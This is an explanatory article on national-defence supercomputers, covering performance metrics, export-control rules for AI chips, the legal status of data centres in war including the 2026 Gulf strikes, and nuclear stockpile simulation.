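# Supercomputers for national defence: why states build them, how they are made reliable and secure, and what follows

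## What defence supercomputers are and what they do

A defence supercomputer is a very large computer that a state builds or controls for military or nuclear-weapons work. States use these machines to simulate how nuclear weapons behave, to turn radar and other sensor data into warning of an attack and, more recently, to train and run artificial intelligence on secret networks. Defence computing is about as old as electronic computing, and the United States was building computers to detect Soviet bombers in the 1950s. Much of the public record is American, and much of that comes from the agencies, laboratories and suppliers that build the machines, so their claims of success deserve some caution.

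### What makes a computer a supercomputer

*Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, uses the word "supercomputer" only for systems that come close to the best sustained performance achievable at the time on demanding problems. The speed required therefore rises as computers improve. In 1994 the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, raised its threshold for a supercomputer from 195 million to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second. The US Department of Energy puts the processor of a modern personal computer at about 150 billion operations per second, roughly 100 times the 1994 threshold, although the two agencies count operations slightly differently.

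Supercomputers are all built from nodes, each containing a few processors (the chips that do the arithmetic) that share a memory. A very fast network joins thousands of nodes so that they can all work on a single job. Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, a technical profile of the highest-ranked American machine, counts 11,136 nodes and 44,544 processors.

The network matters because some problems are hard to divide into independent parts. Searching a large body of data for a pattern is easy to divide, because each computer can search its portion alone and send back what it finds over an ordinary internet connection. Simulating the flow of a fluid is harder. A program typically cuts the space into millions of small cells, gives each processor a block of them, and advances the whole simulation in tiny time steps. Before each new step, every processor needs the latest values along the edges of its neighbours'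 blocks. If one exchange is slow, thousands of processors wait for it. The nodes also need shared storage for the program's starting data, its results and saved copies of a run in progress.

The National Research Council uses the term capability computing for putting the whole machine on one problem, where success is measured by the time to an answer. Capacity computing means running many smaller jobs side by side as cheaply as possible. A large machine can usually do both, but its designers have to decide which to favour.

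### The exaflop, and why the number needs a label

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or flops. A floating-point number has a point, like a decimal point, that can sit anywhere, so a computer can handle very large and very small quantities in the same format. An operation is one addition or multiplication. An exaflop is a billion billion (10¹⁸) operations per second.

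Suppose that all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second and never slept. To match one second of work by an exaflop machine they would need

10¹⁸ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or just under four years. Published versions of this comparison disagree a little. Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), from the magazine of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has humanity still falling short after four years, while the Department of Energy's *Launching a New Class of U.S. Supercomputing* (2022) says nearly five, which would fit a population of about 6.5 billion.

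An exaflop figure means little unless one knows which test produced it. The best-known ranking, TOP500, appears twice a year and uses a program called Linpack, which solves a very large system of linear equations with high-precision numbers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranks LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, first at 2.198 exaflops. On a companion test that makes heavier demands on memory, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), or one per cent of its Linpack speed. Ferreira, in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, describes the companion test as apparently a good match for common scientific and engineering work. The gap is unsurprising, because moving numbers in and out of memory is usually what limits the speed of scientific programs, but it shows how much Linpack can overstate a machine's speed on such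 work.

Using shorter, less exact numbers raises the measured speed. AI programs work well with such numbers, but many physics programs do not. Ferreira reports that El Capitan scored 1.742 exaflops on Linpack in 2024 and 16.7 exaflops, nearly ten times as much, on a mixed-precision test meant to resemble AI work. LineShine's score is only 3.6 times as high on the mixed-precision test as on Linpack, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), largely because it lacks the specialised accelerator chips found in other machines of its class. LineShine came fourth on the mixed-precision test, and experts interviewed by Reuters therefore warned against treating the ranking as proof that China has the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

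People who study AI more often speak of compute, or processing capacity, which they measure in chips, operations or electrical power. The research company Epoch AI converts capacity into equivalents of one widely used Nvidia chip, the H100. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that, by Epoch's November 2026 tally, the largest known AI data centres held 15.8 million H100-equivalents, about 2.1 million of them at the two biggest sites. Counting chips doesn't measure how well the network connects them. Power can also be a poor guide to speed. Tom's Hardware lists Germany's JUPITER Booster at 1.0 exaflop using 15.79 megawatts and the American machine Aurora at 1.012 exaflops using 38.70 megawatts, well over twice the power for nearly the same speed.

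### Three families of machine

Defence supercomputers fall into three families according to the job they do.

Some defence supercomputers simulate weapons. El Capitan, at Livermore, serves stockpile stewardship, the US programme that keeps nuclear weapons certified without explosive tests (National Nuclear Security Administration, *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*, 2024). The simulations calculate, for example, how explosives detonate and how materials behave under extreme conditions.

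Other defence systems process warning and command data in real time, while the events are still going on. SAGE, the Cold War air-defence network whose computers IBM built, combined data from across North America into a single picture of the airspace. These systems are only loosely "supercomputers", because a warning centre needs immediate answers far more than a place in the Linpack ranking, and newer systems may run on cloud services instead of a single large machine. The National Research Council conceded that any sharp line between supercomputers and other computers would be arbitrary, and it counted time-critical intelligence processing among the proper uses of the largest systems.

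The newest family trains or runs AI models. A current AI model is a huge mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called model weights. In training, a computer feeds examples through the function, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights can stay fixed while the model answers requests. They are then stored data, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the standard changes over time, as it does for supercomputers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the US Defense Department asked for $29.5 billion in its fiscal 2027 budget for a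 planned "AI Arsenal" of government-owned AI supercomputers and secure data centres.

Training an AI model resembles running a large simulation because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. Answering requests is closer to capacity computing, with many separate jobs running at once. AI and simulation also use some of the same hardware. The Department of Energy says its laboratories adopted graphics processors, chips first designed for video games, to save electricity, and then found them excellent for AI.

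### Why the families need different engineering

In *The Road to El Capitan*, a Livermore booklet, Auten and Epperly describe a simulation that hits a problem and resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of the calculation. If the program saves its state every hour, a crash sets the run back by at most an hour of work plus the time to reload. The delay is a nuisance in a run that lasts for days, but it does not change the result. Designers can therefore tolerate frequent failures of individual parts and prioritize speed. The software that manages checkpoints takes processor time from the simulation, however, and Auten and Epperly report a pilot effort to move it onto separate processors beside the storage.

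A warning system has no such way back, because a missile track that it failed to process at 3.10 is of little use at 4.10. What matters here is availability, the share of time in which a system is able to do its job, and percentages that sound excellent turn out to be poor:

| Availability | Time out of service in a year |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 3 days 16 hours |
| 99.9% | about 8 hours 46 minutes |
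| 99.99% | about 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | about 5 minutes |

The five minutes of downtime in the last row could still fall during an attack, and an enemy may be able to choose them, so builders duplicate equipment. Each SAGE centre had two complete machines, one of them a backup, so that technicians could do maintenance without interrupting the watch. Builders apply the same thinking to the lines that carry warnings. *Attack Warning* (1987), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, described a programme to keep missile-warning communications uninterrupted. In 1992 GAO reviewed a planned system that would send each warning message over different media at the same time. Such duplication means paying for equipment that mostly stands idle, whereas a weapons laboratory would rather use a second machine for calculations.

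AI adds a kind of failure that neither checkpoints nor standby machines address. A model can give a false answer even when every chip calculates correctly and the program finishes without an error message. Training adjusts the weights to bring outputs closer to the examples, but it does not guarantee correct answers in cases unlike them, and the model often contains no written rule against which an engineer could check a particular answer. Restarting the computer does not change the weights, and a backup running the same weights is likely to repeat the mistake. The remedies have to come from outside the model, through trials on cases with known answers, a separate source of evidence, or a person with the knowledge and time to challenge the answer.

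The contrast is partly a matter of degree, because simulations can also mislead when all the hardware works. As the National Research Council points out, the equations approximate the world and the computer then approximates the equations. A warning computer can likewise process a bad sensor reading without error. But physicists know which equations they used and can compare the results with experiments, and a radar operator can check whether a second radar detects the same object. With a large AI model, it is often unclear what to inspect. A state that puts AI inside a warning system also has to meet both demands at once, because the system must be available at every minute and give correct answers.

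### How much people leave to the machine

People can automate a decision to three degrees. The machine can provide information, recommend an action, or act unless someone stops it.

One US Air Force system, Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), both informs and recommends. It combines hundreds of air-defence radar and data feeds in a single interface (DefenseScoop, 2024), which informs officers but leaves them to work out what to do. The Air National Guard adds that the system uses AI and machine learning to develop courses of action for leaders. These are recommendations that a person must still approve.

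An air-defence program that acts unless stopped could assign an interceptor and launch it after sixty seconds if no officer cancels. (This example is invented; neither source describes CBC2 as working in this way.) The officer can still veto the launch, but it will go ahead if the telephone line is dead or the officer is absent, whereas nothing would happen if the machine only informed or recommended. To make such a system safe, engineers have to protect the officer's means of cancelling at least as carefully as the weapon.

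In practice these categories overlap. Merging hundreds of feeds into one display requires choices about which radar echoes belong to the same aircraft and which to leave out, so an officer who is only being "informed" already depends on how the machine has sorted the data. Approving a recommendation can become a formality if the officer has ninety seconds and one option on the screen. Such pressure seems likely to grow. General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told reporters in 2024 that the speed and scale of conflict were blurring the old divisions between the tactical, operational and strategic levels. He also said he had orders to extend CBC2 from the tactical level to the operational one.

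A computer's size does not indicate its degree of automation. Even the largest weapons simulation only produces output for scientists to read, while a modest computer connected to a launcher could fire it.

### The questions in dispute

The US government says it needs supercomputers for weapons simulation, which the National Nuclear Security Administration presents as the way to judge warheads without exploding them. States also build them for national standing and industry. Gina Tourassi, who directed a national computing centre at Oak Ridge, cited the saying "You must out-compute to out-compete" in the Department of Energy's account, an argument that would hold even if no warhead needed checking.

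Defence supercomputers need to be dependable, which means staying in service and giving correct answers. They also need to be secure against opponents who want to copy or corrupt the data or destroy the building. These aims can conflict, because each extra link or backup copy that keeps a system running is also something else a spy could reach.

A computer that one state builds for its own safety may make another state less safe and lead it to build one too, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. How often this happens with computers, as opposed to missiles, is an empirical question. When LineShine displaced El Capitan in June 2026, officials in Washington could have taken it as a reason to spend more, although a Linpack score is no guide to either country's warning systems and a poor guide to its AI.

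## How civil and military computing share the same machines

An army and a hospital can buy the same model of Nvidia chip. Lawyers call such goods "dual-use", but the term has two legal senses. In export law, an item is dual-use if people can use it for both civil and military ends, even if nobody has yet done so, and governments use the label to help decide who may buy it. In the law of war, an object is dual-use if it serves civilians and armed forces at the same time, and the label matters when an enemy is deciding whether to bomb it. A chip still in its box can be dual-use only in the export sense, whereas a data centre that runs a bank's accounts and an army's maps is dual-use in the wartime sense, even if its chips are all too slow to need an export licence.

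### Technology moves in both directions

While working on SAGE, the air-defence network of the 1950s, IBM gained experience in letting operators at many consoles see and change one shared record within seconds, over telephone lines. Civilian businesses had much the same problem, including airlines, whose booking clerks all sold seats on the same flights. IBM and American Airlines drew on that experience for SABRE, a booking system that came into service in the early 1960s. Through SAGE, IBM also learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, which stores each bit in a tiny magnetised ring, and it put such memory into its commercial computers. It is harder to say how much of IBM's later dominance came from SAGE, since the company was already a big seller of office machines.

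Armed forces now mostly draw on civil computing, rather than the reverse. They collect more sensor data than their own servers can process, as Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) points out, so they rent capacity from commercial cloud companies. Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield-management system on a public cloud, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hosts the US military's Maven Smart System, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it storage and advanced chips that state-owned data centres alone could not, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. But a supplier can also withdraw its service, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to its cloud. This could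 not have happened to a unit running its own machines.

### How export law scores a processor

Export rules mostly work by making the seller apply for a licence, so regulators have to specify which computers need one. They have usually used a measure of speed, and American rules currently use two such measures.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only arithmetic on long, precise 64-bit numbers. The exporter takes each processor's 64-bit speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

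APP = sum of (64-bit speed × weight), where the weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.

A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The unit is the weighted teraflop.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) suits AI chips better, because it gives credit for fast work on short numbers:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits.

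The rule counts a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Chip makers count it the same way on their data sheets.

LineShine's processor, the LX2, shows how the two measures work. The computer scientist Dongarra (2026) lists its speed as 60.3 teraflops on 64-bit numbers, 120.6 on 32-bit and 241.2 on 16-bit. If the LX2 counts as a vector processor, its APP is

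60.3 × 0.9 = 54.3 weighted teraflops,

and if it does not, the same chip scores 18.1. Its TPP is

241.2 × 16 = 3,859.

The 32-bit and 64-bit speeds give the same product, since the chip's speed doubles each time the numbers get half as long.

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP about four times as high. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that about 750 H100s have a maximum combined computing power of 12 million TPP, or roughly 16,000 each. For one chip, that is about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

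The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, puts a data-centre chip in its strictest class once its TPP reaches 4,800 (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also qualifies if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, and a looser class covers some others. Below 4,800, chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both classes, presumably to spare consumer graphics cards.

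The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold, while the LX2, the processor in the world's top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, is below it (though it might still qualify on density). LineShine would need at least 36,000 LX2s to reach its Linpack speed, and together they would have a TPP of about 140 million. A regulator can't use a per-chip limit to determine how many chips an owner has connected.

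### Why a speed limit ages

The Commerce Department's eightfold increase in 1994 settled the matter only briefly. Sellers could ship general-purpose microprocessors under an exception for civil users if the chips fell below a performance limit, which the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised from 6,500 million to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary products keep overtaking any fixed limit, so regulators have to raise it or process licences for office computers.

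Changing the limits does not help if the formula behind them is out of date. The formula used for those limits dated from 1990, according to the *APP/WT Practitioner's Guide* (2006). In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), US officials conceded that it could no longer properly distinguish clusters of cheap, widely available microprocessors from specially ordered vector machines, which they considered more significant for national security. Its replacement, APP, therefore gives more weight to vector processors. APP also leaves out arithmetic on short numbers, which the old formula counted.

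Then AI made short numbers valuable again, and regulators had to count them again, through TPP. TPP resembles a still earlier export measure, which NIST, the US standards institute, described as essentially a rate of processing bits. APP remains in use alongside TPP, and AMD (2026) still publishes APP values for its server processors. The US government has also had to revise the AI-chip controls. It introduced them in October 2022 and rewrote the main criteria a year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

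No formula of this kind can show what a buyer intends. An H100 has the same TPP whether it is used to search for a drug or to pick targets. Regulators therefore add end-use controls, which require a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed such controls on certain items destined for a supercomputer in China, citing China's policy of combining civil and military development. End-use controls address the buyer's intended use more directly, but they depend on the seller knowing the buyer's business.

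### The US chip rules in late 2026

Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company, wherever it was located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (the Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). A rule that took effect on 19 November extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination with a new requirement, except for preapproved entities.

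The rules for China itself had loosened earlier in the year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. They now judge applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the score at which a chip enters the strictest class, so some chips in that class may now be approved. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

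The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports, from a congressional committee's figures, that by 11 May the department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. An approval is not a completed sale, and Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China by November (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). Still, the approvals show that labelling a chip dual-use does little to determine who should be allowed to buy it, since one department approved chips for companies that another had listed as military concerns.

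The largest change in November concerned chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can train a model over the internet by renting computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP across all data centres that work as one linked system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing 2,000 H100s among four buildings that share the work.

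The rule also covers changes of use. If a foreign data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, it may need American permission for hardware it already owns (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people are shown, are exempt. The exemption is probably sensible, but it is hard to enforce because the same chips could quickly be switched to training a model. To detect the change, officials depend largely on records that data centres keep about their own customers.

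The government's power to do this is open to argument. It had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removed a control on exporting the model weights of advanced AI systems, so the rules now concentrate on the hardware.

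### When an enemy may attack a data centre

Under the law of war, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and armed forces may attack only military objectives. According to Just Security, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

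Whether a data centre is a lawful military target depends on its present use and its intended future use. The particular building must be doing military work or be all but certain to do it, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. Processing intelligence or running a targeting program would easily qualify a centre as a target. Storing park rangers' personnel files would not, nor would having trained a military AI model before the war if the centre no longer supports that model. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the centre as civilian.

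It can still be unlawful to attack a military objective. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. There is no agreed way to measure one against the other. Lawyers agree that inconvenience does not count as harm, so a day without online banking would not count, but the failure of a medical service that people's health depends on would. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, which might mean disabling the military servers with a cyber operation instead of a bomb.

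States disagree about how to treat an attack on a building that houses both military and civilian computers. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole of an indivisible building a military objective, and that the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that this damage does count, at least where the attacker can identify those servers. In a data centre with one rack of military servers and ninety-nine racks for hospitals and shops, the choice between these views could determine whether an attack is lawful.

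### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. The strikes impaired two of the UAE's three zones at once (Abuwasel, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, 2026), so customers had much less protection than they had paid for. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and services were still unreliable eleven days later. Further Iranian attacks damaged AWS sites in Bahrain in March and April, according to SMEX.

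It is much less clear what the centres did for any army. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that they supported American military and intelligence networks. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) makes that claim somewhat plausible in general, reporting that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. But this describes Amazon's business as a whole, and the law applies to particular buildings. Just Security found no public evidence of military use at these sites, and notes that the Pentagon normally requires cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises. If the centres did any military work, they were more likely running AI close to the fighting, where delays in sending data matter, than storing files.

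Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. Just Security does not reach a verdict, because the facts are not public, but says the strikes broke the law if the centres had no military use and no near-certain prospect of one. It also criticises the reason Iranian state television gave, that the Guard attacked to identify the centres' military role, because an attacker has to establish that role before launching the drones.

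Iran's legal case depends on what the data centres were used for. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that there would be a serious argument for treating a data centre as a military objective if it materially supported intelligence processing, planning or AI-assisted targeting, but denies that this makes the March strikes lawful. If evidence of such work emerged, Iran could invoke the American and Israeli view of dual-use buildings, under which the ruined civilian servers would not count when civilian harm is weighed against military gain. The ICRC's view would protect Amazon's customers better. The cloud's design would also matter, because an army that keeps copies of its data elsewhere loses little when one centre is destroyed, and a small military gain justifies less civilian harm.

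Questions about data centres will arise for other states as well as Iran. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also raises the possibility that data itself could be a lawful target and that some data-centre staff could lose their protection as civilians.

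The law also requires the defending state to take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from attack. The state can keep military work out of shared buildings, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence data centre, or at least out of those that serve hospitals and banks. This separation loses some of the savings that made the commercial cloud attractive.

### One design, installed twice

Livermore separates secret from unclassified work by using two supercomputers of the same design. It runs secret weapons work on El Capitan and unclassified research on Tuolumne, which has the same processors but is about a tenth of the size.

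Export law barely distinguishes Tuolumne from El Capitan. Their chips are identical and so have the same total processing performance (TPP) score. The systems' adjusted peak performance (APP) scores differ only because one has more processors. If the laboratory moved Tuolumne onto the secret network tomorrow, neither of its scores would change. Only an end-use control could separate the two systems, and it would depend on someone reporting the move.

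The law of war distinguishes more sharply between civil and military computers, but a machine's status can be hard to determine. El Capitan serves a military programme, but it would be a lawful target only if destroying it gave the attacker a definite military advantage. Its calculations about how warheads age might make no difference to a war that lasts a few weeks. Tuolumne, a smaller machine, appears civilian as long as its work is civilian. If an enemy destroyed El Capitan and the laboratory planned to move the weapons calculations to Tuolumne, that intended use could make Tuolumne a military objective before it had run a single secret program.

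The definition of a defence supercomputer has the same difficulty, because it depends on what the state wants the machine for. El Capitan clearly fits. Tuolumne belongs to a weapons laboratory but is used for open science, so whether it fits depends on how much weight one gives to its present work relative to the laboratory's power to change that work. An inspector would learn more about a machine's purpose from its list of users and its network connections than from the markings on its chips.

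## Computing that replaces nuclear tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992, underground in Nevada. It had carried out 1,030 tests since 1945, according to American figures cited in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The weapons laboratories could use a test to find out whether a new design worked or to settle a disagreement about an old one. After 1992 they had to settle such disagreements by other means.

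The U.S. government began stockpile stewardship in 1995. The U.S. Code's *CHAPTER 602* requires a programme that keeps the weapons safe, secure and reliable without underground testing, and that preserves the skills needed to design them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, Congress and successive administrations stopped ordering new warheads and paid for partial refurbishment of the existing ones, along with better ways of judging their condition. The supercomputers are part of the effort to judge the warheads' condition.

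### What the laboratories simulate

Three laboratories share the work. Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia designs most of the rest. Rob Neely, who runs weapons simulation at Livermore, says El Capitan can account for factors including materials, manufacturing imperfections, and "abnormal and hostile environments" (Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*). Explosives, plastics and plutonium change over decades, and engineers want to know whether a changed part, or one that left the factory slightly out of shape, will still do its job. An abnormal environment is an accident such as a fire, in which the warhead must not go off. A hostile environment is an enemy's attempt to destroy the warhead, and Sandia simulates what happens when one warhead detonates near another, as Reuters' *As chip industry chases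 AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) describes.

Flaws are expensive to simulate. If an object is perfectly symmetrical about an axis, a program can calculate one flat slice and infer the rest. A crack on one side breaks the symmetry, and the program then has to cover all three dimensions. Making the cells half as wide gives eight times as many of them, and the time steps usually have to be half as long as well, so the work grows by a factor of

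2³ × 2 = 16.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says El Capitan gives weapons scientists a 20-fold increase in modelling capability. If they used all of it for finer detail, they could halve the width of the simulation cells once, with a little capacity left over. This is one reason the laboratories always seem to need a bigger computer.

### How scientists check the programs

Scientists can check a program by simulating a warhead that the laboratories actually exploded and comparing the result with what the instruments recorded at the time. A mismatch means there is an error in the physics, the numerical method or the measurements.

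Reproducing one nuclear test doesn't show that a program can predict another, because weapons simulations have traditionally contained adjustable numbers that stand in for physics nobody could calculate, and scientists can tune these numbers until the results match. It is better to leave some tests out of the tuning and see whether the program predicts them correctly. But the supply of old tests is fixed and can't cover everything. For instance, no test could have used a fifty-year-old warhead, because testing stopped 47 years after the first atomic bomb was built.

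Experiments supply some of the missing data. In May 2024 a team led by Livermore detonated high explosives in a sealed vessel nearly 1,000 feet underground in Nevada to see how nuclear material behaves under extreme conditions. The experiment was subcritical, meaning it could not start a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and Livermore is using the data to improve its models. Sandia flew a rocket to measure the vibration and air loads on a re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, so that engineers could correct their models about two years before the first flight test of a new warhead, the W93 (ExchangeMonitor's *Sandia sounding rocket test yields data for W93 warhead development*). Livermore has also developed Nightwatch, a temperature logger that sits inside a weapon for decades and records the conditions in which the weapon's parts are ageing.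 Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told senators in May 2026 that his department conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year.

Each of these experiments checks one piece of the physics, and only a full explosion checked all the pieces together. Scientists now rely on the program to combine them, so they need to know how wrong it could be. They compare the margin by which a component exceeds its requirement with the uncertainty in the simulated result. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy for the next one to work. Thousands of simulations, each with slightly different assumptions, give an average of 120, and the scientists think this could be wrong by 10 either way. The margin is 20 and the uncertainty is 10, a comfortable ratio of 2. If ageing reduces the average to 108, the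 margin falls to 8 and the ratio to 0.8, and nobody can promise that the component will work. Engineers could then replace the part, which restores the margin, or improve the simulation, which may reduce the uncertainty.

These results inform a yearly assessment of every type of weapon. Livermore completed its 29th cycle in fiscal year 2024, and Livermore and Los Alamos reviewed each other's weapons. Livermore credits three-dimensional simulation with explaining some anomalies in the stockpile. It doesn't say what they were, so outsiders can't judge whether a smaller computer could have explained them.

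### From ASCI Red to El Capitan

The stewardship programme's first large machine was ASCI Red, at Sandia, named after the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative that paid for it. In the late 1990s it became the first computer to exceed one teraflop on the Linpack test. Sierra, which Livermore brought into service in 2018, reached about 95 petaflops. El Capitan now reaches 1.809 exaflops, about 19 times Sierra's score and 1.8 million times one teraflop. That gain would make the cells only about 37 times narrower by the arithmetic above, because the fourth root of 1.8 million is about 37.

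El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Nextgov. Livermore spent another $100 million on power and cooling for its computing centre because the machine needs 35 megawatts. El Capitan debuted at the top of the TOP500 ranking in November 2024, and the laboratory planned to move it to secret work early in 2025. In the November 2026 ranking it is still second to LineShine. According to Tom's Hardware, it used 29.69 megawatts during the test, compared with LineShine's 42.22.

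Much of the laboratories' work doesn't need a machine as large as El Capitan. In June 2026 Livermore put Lynx, a 952-node cluster, into production for a broad range of simulation and AI jobs, leaving El Capitan for the most demanding ones (ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026)).

### What AI adds

Los Alamos has gone furthest in using commercial AI alongside weapons work. Its Venado supercomputer, built in 2024 for unclassified science, moved to a secret network in 2025. That August it began running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) says that scientists from all three laboratories share the machine, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper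 chips, and will use it for work including studying how plutonium ages, analysing diagnostic data and planning experiments.

Language models do not replace the physics programs. A model can help a scientist write code, search old reports or choose the next experiment, but its prediction that a part will last another twenty years is not evidence that the part will. Livermore has similar plans for El Capitan, including AI assistants trained on classified data (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory). Officials at both laboratories speak of faster discovery, but they have published no measurement of how much time the models save in weapons work. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia praise the project in the same announcement, but both companies have a commercial interest in it.

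Los Alamos is preparing two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Mission will replace Crossroads and do secret work, while Vision will do unclassified research. HPE (2025), which is building both, says they are part of a $370 million investment by the Department of Energy. As of July 2026 neither was running. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) reported that a first server with Nvidia's new Vera processor was arriving that summer for trials, and that the first part of Mission, called Starlight, was due later in the year. Full deployment of both machines was planned for 2027 and 2028. The laboratory expects each Rubin graphics chip in the new machines to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of the equivalent chip in Venado.

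Weapons simulations need fast 64-bit, or double-precision, arithmetic more than they need AI performance, because the extra precision keeps rounding errors from building up. An analyst told Reuters that Nvidia's Rubin chips are by some measures worse at double precision than their predecessors, and Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's supercomputers, called the outlook "a bit stressful". Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing, and AMD is releasing a version of its chips for scientists. Sandia has nevertheless been testing chips from NextSilicon, a small Israeli company, and they passed a round of general trials in May 2026. For thirty years the weapons laboratories could count on chipmakers to share most of their priorities. That seems to be ending, and Mission, a supercomputer for nuclear weapons work, will run on chips whose main market is AI.

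### Does certification need ever larger computers?

The case for building these machines can be set out as follows:

1. The United States must be able to certify that its nuclear weapons are safe and will work.
2. It cannot explode them to find out.
3. Without explosions, only ever better simulation can support the certificate.
4. It must therefore keep building faster supercomputers.

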